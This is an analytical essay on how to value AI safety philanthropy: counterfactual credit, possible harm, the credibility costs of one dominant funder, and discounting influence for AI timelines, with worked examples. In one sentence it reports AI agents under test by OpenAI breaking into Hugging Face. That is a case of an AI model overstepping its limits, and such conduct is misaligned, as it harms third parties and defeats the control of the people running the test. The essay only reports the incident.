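A grant usually causes well under 100% of the influence that follows it, because some of that influence would have happened anyway. The influence it does cause may be harmful, and the funder's money can make people trust a centre less, so an appraiser has to allow for both.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a professor's lab has influence worth 100 units over five years. Without the grant, there was an even chance that another funder would have paid for the same lab. If nobody had, the professor's university post and reputation would still have given them influence worth 40 units. The expected influence without the grant is half of 100 plus half of 40, or 70 units, so the grant's counterfactual share is 30%. Counting the other funder but not the professor's existing reputation would give 50%.

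All the main cases need a similar correction. Krueger already had his Cambridge post when the Long-Term Future Fund supported him. Russell was already eminent and had a large application pending at the National Science Foundation, so a refusal from Open Philanthropy might only have delayed his centre. There is a stronger case for crediting the grant to CSET, because few donors would have put $55 million into a new think tank on such a speculative subject. But Matheny would probably have advised the government even if he had worked elsewhere.

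If a grant pays for something another funder would have supported, that funder can spend its money on its next-best project instead, so the grant has in effect paid for that project. This could be very good if the other funder has sound judgement and a long queue of applicants, or nearly worthless if it already has more money than it can spend well.

### Students whom other funders turned down

Doctoral students are a hard case, as Adam Gleave explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report. Governments, universities and supervisors' grants already pay for most of the students a safety funder would want, so the fund's applicants are disproportionately people whom other funders rejected, a problem known as adverse selection. The fund has to choose between star students, who would have found the money elsewhere, and students with no other offers, who may not achieve much.

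The best applicants are strong students whom other funders turned away for reasons unrelated to ability. The fund gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate. He was ineligible for most British scholarships, partly because of post-Brexit rules on foreign students. He had five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge, so Gleave worried much less about adverse selection in his case.

Gleave also thought that the fund's grants for doctorates had most often "merely accelerated" the recipients' entry into a programme. Suppose a grant has a 20% chance of creating a 30-year research career that would not otherwise have happened, and an 80% chance of starting one a year early. Its expected effect is 6.8 extra years of research, six of which come from the less likely outcome. (The early year is worth more if advanced AI is close.) The value of funding doctorates therefore depends mostly on how often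 it changes somebody's career, which a survey of graduates won't reveal. A funder could learn more by finding out what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected.

Gleave thinks that funding students already in a doctoral programme changes careers even less often, because most of them will carry on anyway. Their topics are also hard to change. He estimated a 25% chance that one Oxford student would not switch to more directly useful work within three years, in which case he said he would regret the grant.

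### Splitting the bill

The Long-Term Future Fund made its refund deal with the Survival and Flourishing Fund because it expected that fund to want to support Krueger too. With the full refund, the Long-Term Future Fund would pay 40% of the cost. That is a fair way to split the cost, but it is little evidence of what either funder caused.

If either funder would have paid the whole $200,000 alone, neither one's decision made any difference to the lab, so each has a counterfactual share of zero. If the lab needed both, each can truthfully say that nothing would have happened without it, so the two shares add up to 200%. An appraiser adding up several funders' achievements should divide the credit, perhaps by cost, so that the shares total 100%. A funder deciding whether to give should ignore that division and ask what will happen if it says no.

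Funders often have to guess how much credit a grant deserves. The Long-Term Future Fund paid a quarter of what the research group Rethink Priorities had requested, because Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, guessed that this was the fund's fair share given the group's other funding prospects. The fund itself had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million for its own budget. When funders rely on each other's money and judgement like this, one refusal may lead to another, so a grant that looks easy to replace may have mattered a good deal.

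### When influence might do harm

A grant that fails usually wastes only the money, but one that helps pass a bad law also does harm. Muehlhauser gives an example of how much this sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a grant will do good or harm) matters. A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the chance of achieving nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

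The first two rows of the table are his, and the other two continue the pattern.

| Chance of +100 units | Chance of no effect | Chance of −100 units | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 units | No benefit to buy |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | −20 units | The grant does harm on average |

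Muehlhauser concludes that hits-based giving can tolerate more grants that do nothing than grants that backfire. He had encountered uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm more often in AI governance than in grants to machine learning researchers, although those had some too. On that view, an appraiser should discount CSET's influence for possible harm more heavily than Krueger's.

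Muehlhauser was also the grant investigator for CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* calls the grant an excellent bet by hits-based standards but warns, without giving a probability, that CSET could do harm by attracting premature regulation. At the odds in the second row of the table, this risk would have halved the grant's value, as if Open Philanthropy had paid $110 million for a centre that could do no harm. CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, so Open Philanthropy's private doubts may have been stronger.

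The counterfactual share applies to harm as well. If another donor would have launched a similar centre, Open Philanthropy deserves less credit for the centre's good advice and less blame for its bad advice. But a lack of other willing funders can also be a warning. Suppose five funders reject a project because they think it will backfire, and a sixth, the most optimistic, pays for it. The sixth funder's counterfactual share is 100%, and it has probably misjudged the risk.

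### Fellows in Washington

Funding can also damage a field's credibility. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical expertise in government. The Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

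Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction risk would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other present harms. She also thought licensing advanced AI, which some of Open Philanthropy's grantees supported, would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from.

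Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that rules on the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most. Horizon's director said the programme did not screen people for their beliefs about AI risk or pursue particular policies. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research, and the senators' offices said senators made the decisions.

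These replies deal fairly well with the accusation that the funder was giving orders. They are weaker on agenda-setting, because a funder can change what Washington discusses by deciding which specialists can afford to work there. Levine also would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant, and Horizon's director did not say how much of his budget still came from Open Philanthropy, which can't have helped their case.

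Coverage became harsher as the story spread. In a Fortune newsletter days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The case for the programme was that Congress lacks people who understand technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Horizon as a pipeline of tech-savvy public servants, but also noted that Horizon's first funder had been an early supporter of OpenAI.

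It is hard to say how much damage any of this did. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from 2025, reports nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. So offices were still accepting fellows after the Politico story, but nobody can tell how many declined. One of the hosts was Senator Jim Banks, who later introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Other programmes also place technical fellows in Congress, so some of these offices would have had one anyway.

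The donors did act on the criticism of their investments. In early 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna said they did this partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

### One funder, many grantees

The attacks became more partisan in 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe senior Pentagon officials denouncing effective altruism in September. The defence secretary accused it of trying to strong-arm the military. Open Philanthropy paid CSET to reach such officials, so a link to the movement could now be a handicap with them. The effective altruism label may have lost credibility even as concern about AI risk gained it. Public worry seems to have grown, with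 63% of Americans in one poll seeing at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went further. Its article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated campaign to win public support for slowing AI down. The article relies heavily on shared donors, past jobs and accounts on an effective altruism forum, which show that people know each other but not that they planned anything. It includes the Forecasting Research Institute among these connections and says the institute gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. But the institute's expert panel predicted some of the latest arrival dates for AGI in any recent survey, which do little to help a campaign for an urgent slowdown.

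Even so, such stories are easy to write when one funder dominates, and they harm the grantees as well as the funder. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research helped to investigate. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A hostile reader could add that Coefficient Giving's main donors put money into OpenAI's biggest rival. These ties give people an excuse to ignore Redwood's findings, even though they don't make the findings wrong.

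An appraiser can also count the credibility that the funder's other grantees lose because of the grant. Suppose a funder supports 100 centres, each with credibility worth 10 units, and is considering a fellowship that would produce 50 units of influence. If the publicity makes every centre 3% less credible, the funder loses 30 units, which leaves a net gain of 20. At 5%, the net gain is zero. A funder with only two such centres would lose 0.6 units at 3%, so a grant can be a good idea for a small funder but a bad one for Coefficient Giving.

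More donors would help only if they behaved well. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to spend heavily on politics, and warns that money flowing "too narrowly and visibly" will galvanise opponents. He wants it to go to a wider range of organisations. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action, a safety group that calls for transparency but passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political committees. Critics are unlikely to distinguish carefully between that money and a grant for doctoral students.

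In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi rejects the claim that warnings about AI are marketing or attempted regulatory capture, because the companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction and worried employees keep resigning. He also says it became much easier to meet lawmakers after the Hugging Face attack and a researcher's widely read resignation. The safety advocate Nate Soares, who used to struggle for attention, planned to meet one representative and ended up meeting about six. Appraisers should be careful about crediting a grant for meetings from that autumn, since recent events had made lawmakers keen to talk to almost anyone who understood the subject.

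### An insular circle

One critic inside the field, the former head of an advocacy group, checked the public biographies of grantmaking staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. He also complained that the funders apply no formal criteria to most governance applications, so nobody can check their judgement. His own group had depended on donors in the field, which gave him a reason to be annoyed. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers did at least score applications, and Evan Hubinger withdrew from a decision about a researcher he was mentoring. But Bergal chaired that fund while employed by Open Philanthropy, so approvals from both would not have been independent.

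Coefficient Giving responds that it supports people who disagree with it and with each other. Berger and Oehlsen cite two papers from groups it has funded. One found that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. Coefficient Giving also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged the funder's views.

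This is good evidence that the funder tolerates disagreement, but it doesn't fully answer Raji. Both biology papers are about catastrophe, and paying for both sides of that argument still keeps catastrophe on the agenda. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving expects many strong applicants to disagree significantly with its staff. It also says that familiarity with its broad perspective will probably improve an applicant's chances, and it excludes work with no major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A funder is entitled to specialise, but many outsiders object to the choice of subject, and more disagreement among grantees won't resolve that objection.

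### Paying for influence before knowing what to ask for

In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of policy goals that he was confident would help, but Open Philanthropy was already funding training and advice for governments. The argument was that demands for government action would grow as AI improved, and that somebody would be advising officials by then.

The argument for waiting is that influence without a clear purpose can easily serve a bad one. Suppose a policy is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. A centre committed to the policy in advance has an expected value of zero. A centre that can find out which it is, and stays quiet if the policy is harmful, has an expected value of 50. If its research gives the right answer only 80% of the time, that falls to 30, because it will sometimes promote a harmful policy and sometimes stay quiet about a good one.

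Early funding therefore makes sense for centres willing to do the research first and then say nothing. This is hard for a think tank, which needs hearings and press coverage to keep its donors happy. It is even harder for former staff in government, who have to make decisions whether or not the research is finished. Vague goals also cause suspicion. Horizon says it does not pursue particular policies, which friendly listeners take as a sign of independence and hostile ones as evasion.

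On balance, the case for funding CSET's kind of advice early was reasonable in 2019, and stronger than the case for paying lobbyists. It is weaker now, because by 2025 Berger and Oehlsen could name bills they considered valuable, including California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to adopt certain safety practices. A centre that asks for policy money in 2026 should be able to name at least one decision it hopes to change, so that the funder can judge beforehand whether the change would be good.

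## Discounting for the chance that AI arrives first

A grant can cause influence of exactly the right kind and still be a waste if advanced AI arrives before anyone can use it. An appraiser can allow for this by valuing each future year separately and adding up the results:

value = the sum over years of (survival probability in year t) × (share of full influence available in year t) × (value of a full year of influence)

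Survival probability is the chance that influence can still matter in year t. The simplest assumption is that it stops mattering when transformative AI arrives. A new lab's share of full influence starts low and rises as the lab develops. The value of a full year is what the lab would achieve in a year at full strength, corrected for what would have happened anyway and for possible harm.

Suppose a lab's full influence is worth 100 units a year, and AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The university's name gives the lab 10% of its full influence in each of the first two years. The first papers raise that to 50% in the third year, and the lab reaches full influence in the fourth. The chance that AI still hasn't arrived by the end of each year is 90%, 81%, 73% and 66%, so the four years are worth about 9, 8, 36 and 66 units, or 119 in total. If there were no chance of AI arriving,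 the total would be 170.

### Why a slow start costs so much

Build-up time is the delay between a grant and its first year of influence. When timelines are short, build-up time matters far more than how long the influence lasts. The table shows the expected years of full influence from three hypothetical centres, each of which has no influence during build-up and full influence afterwards.

| Centre | 3% yearly chance of AI arriving | 20% yearly chance of AI arriving |
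|---|---|---|
| Five years to build up, then ten years of influence | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Five years to build up, then twenty years of influence | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Two years to build up, then ten years of influence | 8.0 | 2.3 |

At 3%, doubling the period of influence raises the centre's value by 74%, while building it three years faster adds only 10%. At 20%, the longer period adds 11%, while building it faster nearly doubles the value. This is because a delay pushes back every year of influence, including the early ones, which are the most likely to happen, whereas a longer period only adds years at the end. At 20%, even the first of those extra years has less than a 3% chance of coming before AI does.

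If the chance that AI arrives is a constant h each year, the expected influence of even a centre that starts at full strength and lasts forever is at most (1 − h)/h years. That is about 32 years when h is 3%, but only four when h is 20%. A permanent endowment is therefore a poor buy for a funder with very short timelines, however prestigious the university.

### Turning a forecast into a survival probability

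If AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, the survival probability after t years is (1 − h)^t, because AI must fail to arrive in each of those years. The median arrival date is when this probability falls to one half, after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − h) years.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Median wait | Survival after 5 years | Survival after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.8 years | 86% | 74% |
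| 6% | 11.2 years | 73% | 54% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 17% | 3% |

Conversely, a median T years away implies a yearly chance of h = 1 − 0.5^(1/T). A median of 2050, which is 24 years away, gives about 2.8%, and a median of 2030 gives about 16%.

Real forecasts rarely imply a constant yearly chance of arrival. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. He gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after, which leaves 24% for 2037 or later. A constant yearly chance with the same four-year median would leave only about 15%. The longer tail makes sense because if such AI hasn't arrived by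 2035, today's methods have probably run into a serious obstacle. An appraiser who has the whole forecast should take the survival probabilities directly from it.

Planning only for the median date is a worse mistake than assuming a constant chance. A funder who treated Kokotajlo's median of 2030 as the deadline would have seen no value in a lab that became useful in January 2033, even though Kokotajlo's numbers implied a 37% chance that the lab would be in time. Conversely, a funder who plans for 2050 and counts every earlier year at full value ignores the substantial chance that AI arrives in the 2030s.

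Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses books as an example. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving by then, so a book project keeps 80% of its expected value. He once thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

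Averaging can also go wrong when forecasters disagree. Suppose an appraiser gives equal weight to a 3% and a 20% yearly chance of AI arriving. The first centre in the earlier table is worth 7.3 years of influence at 3% and 1.2 at 20%, which averages to 4.2. Averaging the two rates first, to 11.5%, gives only 2.9 years. The first method is right because it accounts for the chance that the 3% forecaster is correct and the influence lasts longer.

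### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed attempt to compare field-building programmes numerically is a set of models that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety commissioned in 2023. The models use a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

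The models value a professor's year of work at ten times a scientist's, and a doctoral student's at a tenth of a scientist's. They also discount later work because some people leave the field. They calculate a programme's benefit as the number of QARYs with the programme minus the number without it.

They treat research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. A year of research now is therefore worth about six years of the same research done eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate. Anyone who thought research became 20% more valuable each year would trade a year of research now for less than a quarter of a year then.

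| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
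| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The adjustments for delay, productivity and people leaving the field cut the high school fellowship's score about 70-fold and the conference programmes' scores about 14-fold. They cut the student group's score about 20-fold, less than the fellowship's, because some of the group's members were already doctoral students. The student group ranked first among the four programmes for students at very high discount rates and tied for last at very low ones.

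The 800-fold difference in estimated value for money between the party and the doctorate shouldn't be taken literally. The party cost about $15 per person, so even a tiny assumed change in what professors work on produces an enormous score. The doctoral student's score assumes that the benefit ends with the funding, which leaves out the student's later career and the effect on colleagues that Adam Gleave hoped for at Cambridge. The modellers described their numbers as first guesses, and found that switching between two reasonable views about which research topics matter could change the estimated benefit a thousandfold.

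The models also give no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so most of what Open Philanthropy wanted from CSET would score zero. Someone evaluating credibility grants can use the method, especially its treatment of delay, but not the rankings.

### Discounting twice

The 20% discount is easy to misuse because it mostly reflects how research fields grow, rather than the chance that AI arrives first. The modellers' main reason for it was that young fields tend to grow exponentially, so an early researcher is scarcer and has more effect on the field's direction. They thought this could justify even 30%, and noted that shorter timelines would also raise the rate.

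An appraiser can reasonably discount later work by 20% a year for growth and then multiply by the probability that AI has not yet arrived, since these are separate reasons to value later work less. But raising the discount to 30% because AI seems close, and then also applying a 10% yearly chance of arrival, counts the same risk twice. Research eight years away would then keep 2.5% of its value instead of about 7%.

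Grantmakers can discount for AI timelines twice even without an explicit discount rate. One might estimate that a lab will have influence for only four years "because of timelines", when it would otherwise have influence for ten, and a colleague might then multiply those four years by their survival probabilities. The safest approach is to estimate how the lab would develop if AI never arrived, and to account for the arrival date only through the survival probabilities.

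Other dangers can have their own rate. If each year brings a 10% chance that AI arrives and a separate 2% chance that some other disaster makes the work useless, the yearly survival probability is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%.

### Build capacity first, or work on the problem now?

Researchers were arguing about timing long before the current forecasts. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that specific research on a distant danger is easy to waste. Somebody might spend ten years on the wrong risk, or solve a problem mainstream scientists would have solved anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it could plausibly make specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

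Some work is more valuable when done early, such as correcting a movement's direction, acquiring lasting skills or recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord thought an early start might multiply the value of this work by ten. Some tasks also have stages that people must complete in order, though he was less sure how early they would need to start.

This argument favors building academic standing. Ord counted political influence as a resource that people can apply to whatever turns out to matter most. He also advised against early research, except for work that gives the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers. Funders later hoped for something similar at Berkeley and Cambridge.

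However, he assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He also counted only gains that need little upkeep as lasting self-improvement, which excludes influence that depends on one director or on one party holding the White House.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to work on the problem sooner. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to prepare for it. If it comes early, only the people already working on it can help, so each of them matters more. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with one aimed at the five decades after that ("later"), by multiplying three ratios:

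value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (usefulness of today's work for soon ÷ its usefulness for later) × (total work that later will receive ÷ total work that soon will receive)

The last ratio follows from assuming that each doubling of effort on a problem of unknown difficulty adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Under that assumption, an extra year of work does ten times as much good on a problem that will receive 100 years of work in total as on one that will receive 1,000.

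Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was much less likely.

Cotton-Barratt then built a second model in which work attracts more work. If someone adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher for as long as the field grows. The comparison therefore depends on how much work each problem has already had. The median estimate was that early arrival had received a third as much as later arrival, so work on early arrival is worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much. Work aimed at later arrival is then about one and a half times as valuable.

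The second model is closer to what a credibility grant is supposed to do, but it assumes that the boost starts immediately. A new lab that needs five years to build up would miss the scenarios in which AI arrives earliest. The model also assumes that growth never levels off before AI arrives, which Cotton-Barratt considered unrealistic and favourable to later work.

The inputs were also very uncertain. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. The researchers thought AI was only about a fifth as likely to come soon as later. If the two now seem equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so work on early arrival would come out ahead in both. But the other medians should have changed too, because far more people now take early arrival seriously.

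### The last year before arrival

The basic formula values every full year of influence equally, but influence may be worth most just before AI arrives, when governments and companies are making their biggest decisions. The nuclear experts whom the Carnegie Corporation began funding in 1983 had their greatest success in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing.

Suppose that a centre's influence matters only in the last year before AI arrives. If the yearly chance of arrival is 20%, the centre that needs five years to build up and then has ten years of influence has a 23% chance of being at full strength in that year. If the yearly chance is 3%, the figure is almost the same, at 22%.

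At 20% a year, there is a 74% chance that the crucial year comes while the centre is still building up. At 3%, there is a 61% chance that it comes after the centre's influence has ended. If influence is worth most at the end, a funder with short timelines needs a fast start, and a funder with long timelines needs someone to maintain the centre's standing for decades.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models some of this. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides its spending between research and influence over how AI develops. The chance of a good outcome depends on how much of each the funder has accumulated when AGI arrives. Influence can decay if the funder's contacts are at a company that falls behind. It can also become more expensive as other groups compete for the same people's attention.

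On their best guesses, and assuming the safety problem is moderately hard, the funder should spend about 30% of its capital a year during the 2020s if the median date for AGI is 2030, about 12% if it is 2040, and 10% if it is 2050. They estimated that the actual rate in 2022 was at most 3%. The best plans split the money roughly equally between research and influence, but spending on influence fell faster after 2030, probably because of the growing competition.

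Cook and Corlouer also allowed for a "fire alarm", a short period in which everybody knows AGI is coming and the funder can spend what it has left. If the funder could use 20% of its money during a year of warning, the plan did 56% better than with no warning. The possibility of a warning also increased how much the funder should spend beforehand. Late money probably achieves more when trained and trusted people are already there to use it.

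Their inputs were guesses, and no real funder controls the whole field's money. But their argument that influence gets more expensive seems right for academic standing. In a crisis, a professor who has been advising a ministry for six years can offer something that a new centre can't buy with any amount of money.

### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

A survival probability measures how likely each scenario is, but a grant may also achieve more in some scenarios than in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, calls this difference leverage. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

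People usually argue for concentrating on 2027 because few people are preparing for it and the risk of AI taking over is higher. People worried about AI are also unusually close to the leading companies now, and would probably have less influence if AI took longer or if China moved ahead. But longer timelines let more people, money and knowledge accumulate. MacAskill and Taylor add that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well. They estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because very fast progress could leave a few people with extreme power.

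MacAskill and Taylor conclude that experienced people who can start work immediately may do the most good by planning for short timelines. They suggest that funders plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. That conclusion is fairly robust for university grants, which are slow to spend. The estimates behind it are much less robust. Their separate estimates of the future's value in the 2027 scenario differ by a factor of about five, and they say that the order of the scenarios could have been reversed if they had made their guesses on another day.

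Delaney's *What timelines to act on* traces many other disagreements to one about how likely AI is to turn out well. People who think it probably will tend to see the danger as concentrated in the fastest scenarios, so they want to work on those. People who think AI will probably end in disaster may see the fast scenarios as hopeless and work on slow ones, where they might still succeed. Both groups are trying to work where they can change the outcome, so how much extra weight a funder should give early arrival depends on its view of the risk as well as its timelines.

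Delaney leans towards shorter timelines and suggests planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. This rule is convenient for someone choosing a job, but a funder can do better by weighting every date by its likelihood, which Delaney agrees is the right method in theory.

In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt went further, arguing that most people in the field should focus on short timelines. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less likely to be useful if AI arrives sooner.

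He may well be right about technical research, where a method for testing today's AI models can lead to better methods later. This is less true of credibility, because a funder who pays only for quick briefings until 2030 can't then buy the graduates and reputation that a lab would have built up over those years. Delaney makes the same exception for building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. The extra weight for short timelines is therefore a good reason to prefer grants with quick results, but not to assume that they will eventually produce what slow grants do.

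### Influence after AGI

The calculation so far assumes that influence becomes worthless when AI arrives. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord gives a reason to doubt this. He compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It might need six months to 20 years to learn a senior role, depending on the job, because some knowledge comes only from watching events unfold and earning people's trust. Governments would still make decisions in the meantime.

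An appraiser can give each year after AI arrives a fraction of its normal value instead of none. If that fraction is 10% and the yearly chance of arrival is 3%, the centre with five years of build-up and ten years of influence becomes only 4% more valuable. With a 20% yearly chance, its value rises by about 75%, because most of its working life would come after AI arrives. The funders with the shortest timelines therefore have the most reason to think about what their grantees could do after that point.

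The fraction could also be close to zero. If AI takes over, nobody will consult professors. If things go well, officials may prefer to ask an AI system, which would be quicker and perhaps better informed. Academic standing seems most likely to keep its value where people want a trusted human to check the AI's answers. Neither Ord nor anyone else has good evidence on how often people would want this.

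The choice of milestone matters for the same reason. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He treats its arrival as the deadline for having an impact. The first AI that can replace human researchers is an earlier milestone, and a funder that assumes all influence ends there will undervalue every slow grant.

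### Hedging across dates

Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so a funder unsure when AI will arrive should usually pay for several kinds. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late arrival rather than one plan for both. Wiblin reports that Ord similarly wants people to specialise in different time horizons. Somebody inside an AI company can work on next year's risks while a first-year doctoral student prepares for the late 2030s.

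A funder can't tell whether it is hedging without looking at what everyone else is doing. Ord thinks governments pay too little attention to the chance that AI arrives early, but that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it. If he is right, one more slow university grant could balance the field's portfolio, even if the funder expects AI to arrive soon. He admits that it's hard to know what the full portfolio contains.

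Forecasts have also moved in both directions, which makes it risky to commit everything to one date. *Broad Timelines* reports that the average AGI forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years away to about five over a five-year period. Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, while Ege Erdil, who had expected a much longer wait, moved his earlier. A funder that had closed its slow programmes because of Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2027 would have had reason to regret it when he revised that date.

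A funder that bets on a date also puts credibility at risk. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that a large effort premised on AI arriving early could look silly if it didn't, and make it harder to win attention for later risks. Ord now has the same worry about 2027, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. If AI hasn't transformed the world by 2028, officials may be more willing to meet again with a professor who gave them a range of dates than with people who told them it would happen by then.

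## Choosing a form of grant when time may be short

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, though he would only defend 1% with much confidence and thought it could quite plausibly be more than a century away. He called the twenty-year window "urgent" for a philanthropist because philanthropy had often taken a very long time to pay off. Yet he still favoured slow work and thought philanthropy was especially well placed to give fields and institutions steady support as they grew. That meant choosing groups largely for their leadership and mission rather than for any immediate plan. A five-year grant to a new university centre fits that view well.

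Ten years later the same organisation, now Coefficient Giving, is in much more of a hurry. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away, mainly because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of the leading companies and day-to-day experience with the models. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be ready to spend it. They need time to hire and plan, so it considers money they receive now more valuable than money they receive in two years. A funder with long timelines could easily agree with that reasoning, so faster spending is only partly evidence of shorter timelines.

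In 2025, Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. According to *Claire Zabel*, a Coefficient Giving staff profile, the team looks for and carries out new projects that she thinks would be especially helpful in that case. From 2018 to 2024 she ran the organisation's capacity-building team, which takes a slower approach. The other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across different arrival dates.

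Coefficient Giving also spends more of its time creating grantees. In what it calls active grantmaking, staff decide what project is missing, find somebody who could run it and persuade that person to take the money. This takes much more staff time than assessing applications. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving said it had moved further towards active grantmaking as its timelines shortened, and had closed a request for proposals to free up staff. One project it wanted somebody to start was a "high-credibility" scorecard of AI companies. The scorecard needs credibility because companies could easily ignore one from people nobody respects.

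Headhunting can hold back academic field-building because an assistant professor whom no grantmaker has heard of is unlikely to be on anybody's list of possible founders, but could answer an open call. One commenter on the May post, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that staff time had to be so scarce. That fund's temporary grantmakers investigate for a month or two and then give away millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. The post's author replied that the fund mostly responds to applications, whereas much of the work at Coefficient Giving would go into strategy and finding founders. In 2016, Karnofsky also considered senior staff time scarcer than money, and he saw few grants that were ready to make.

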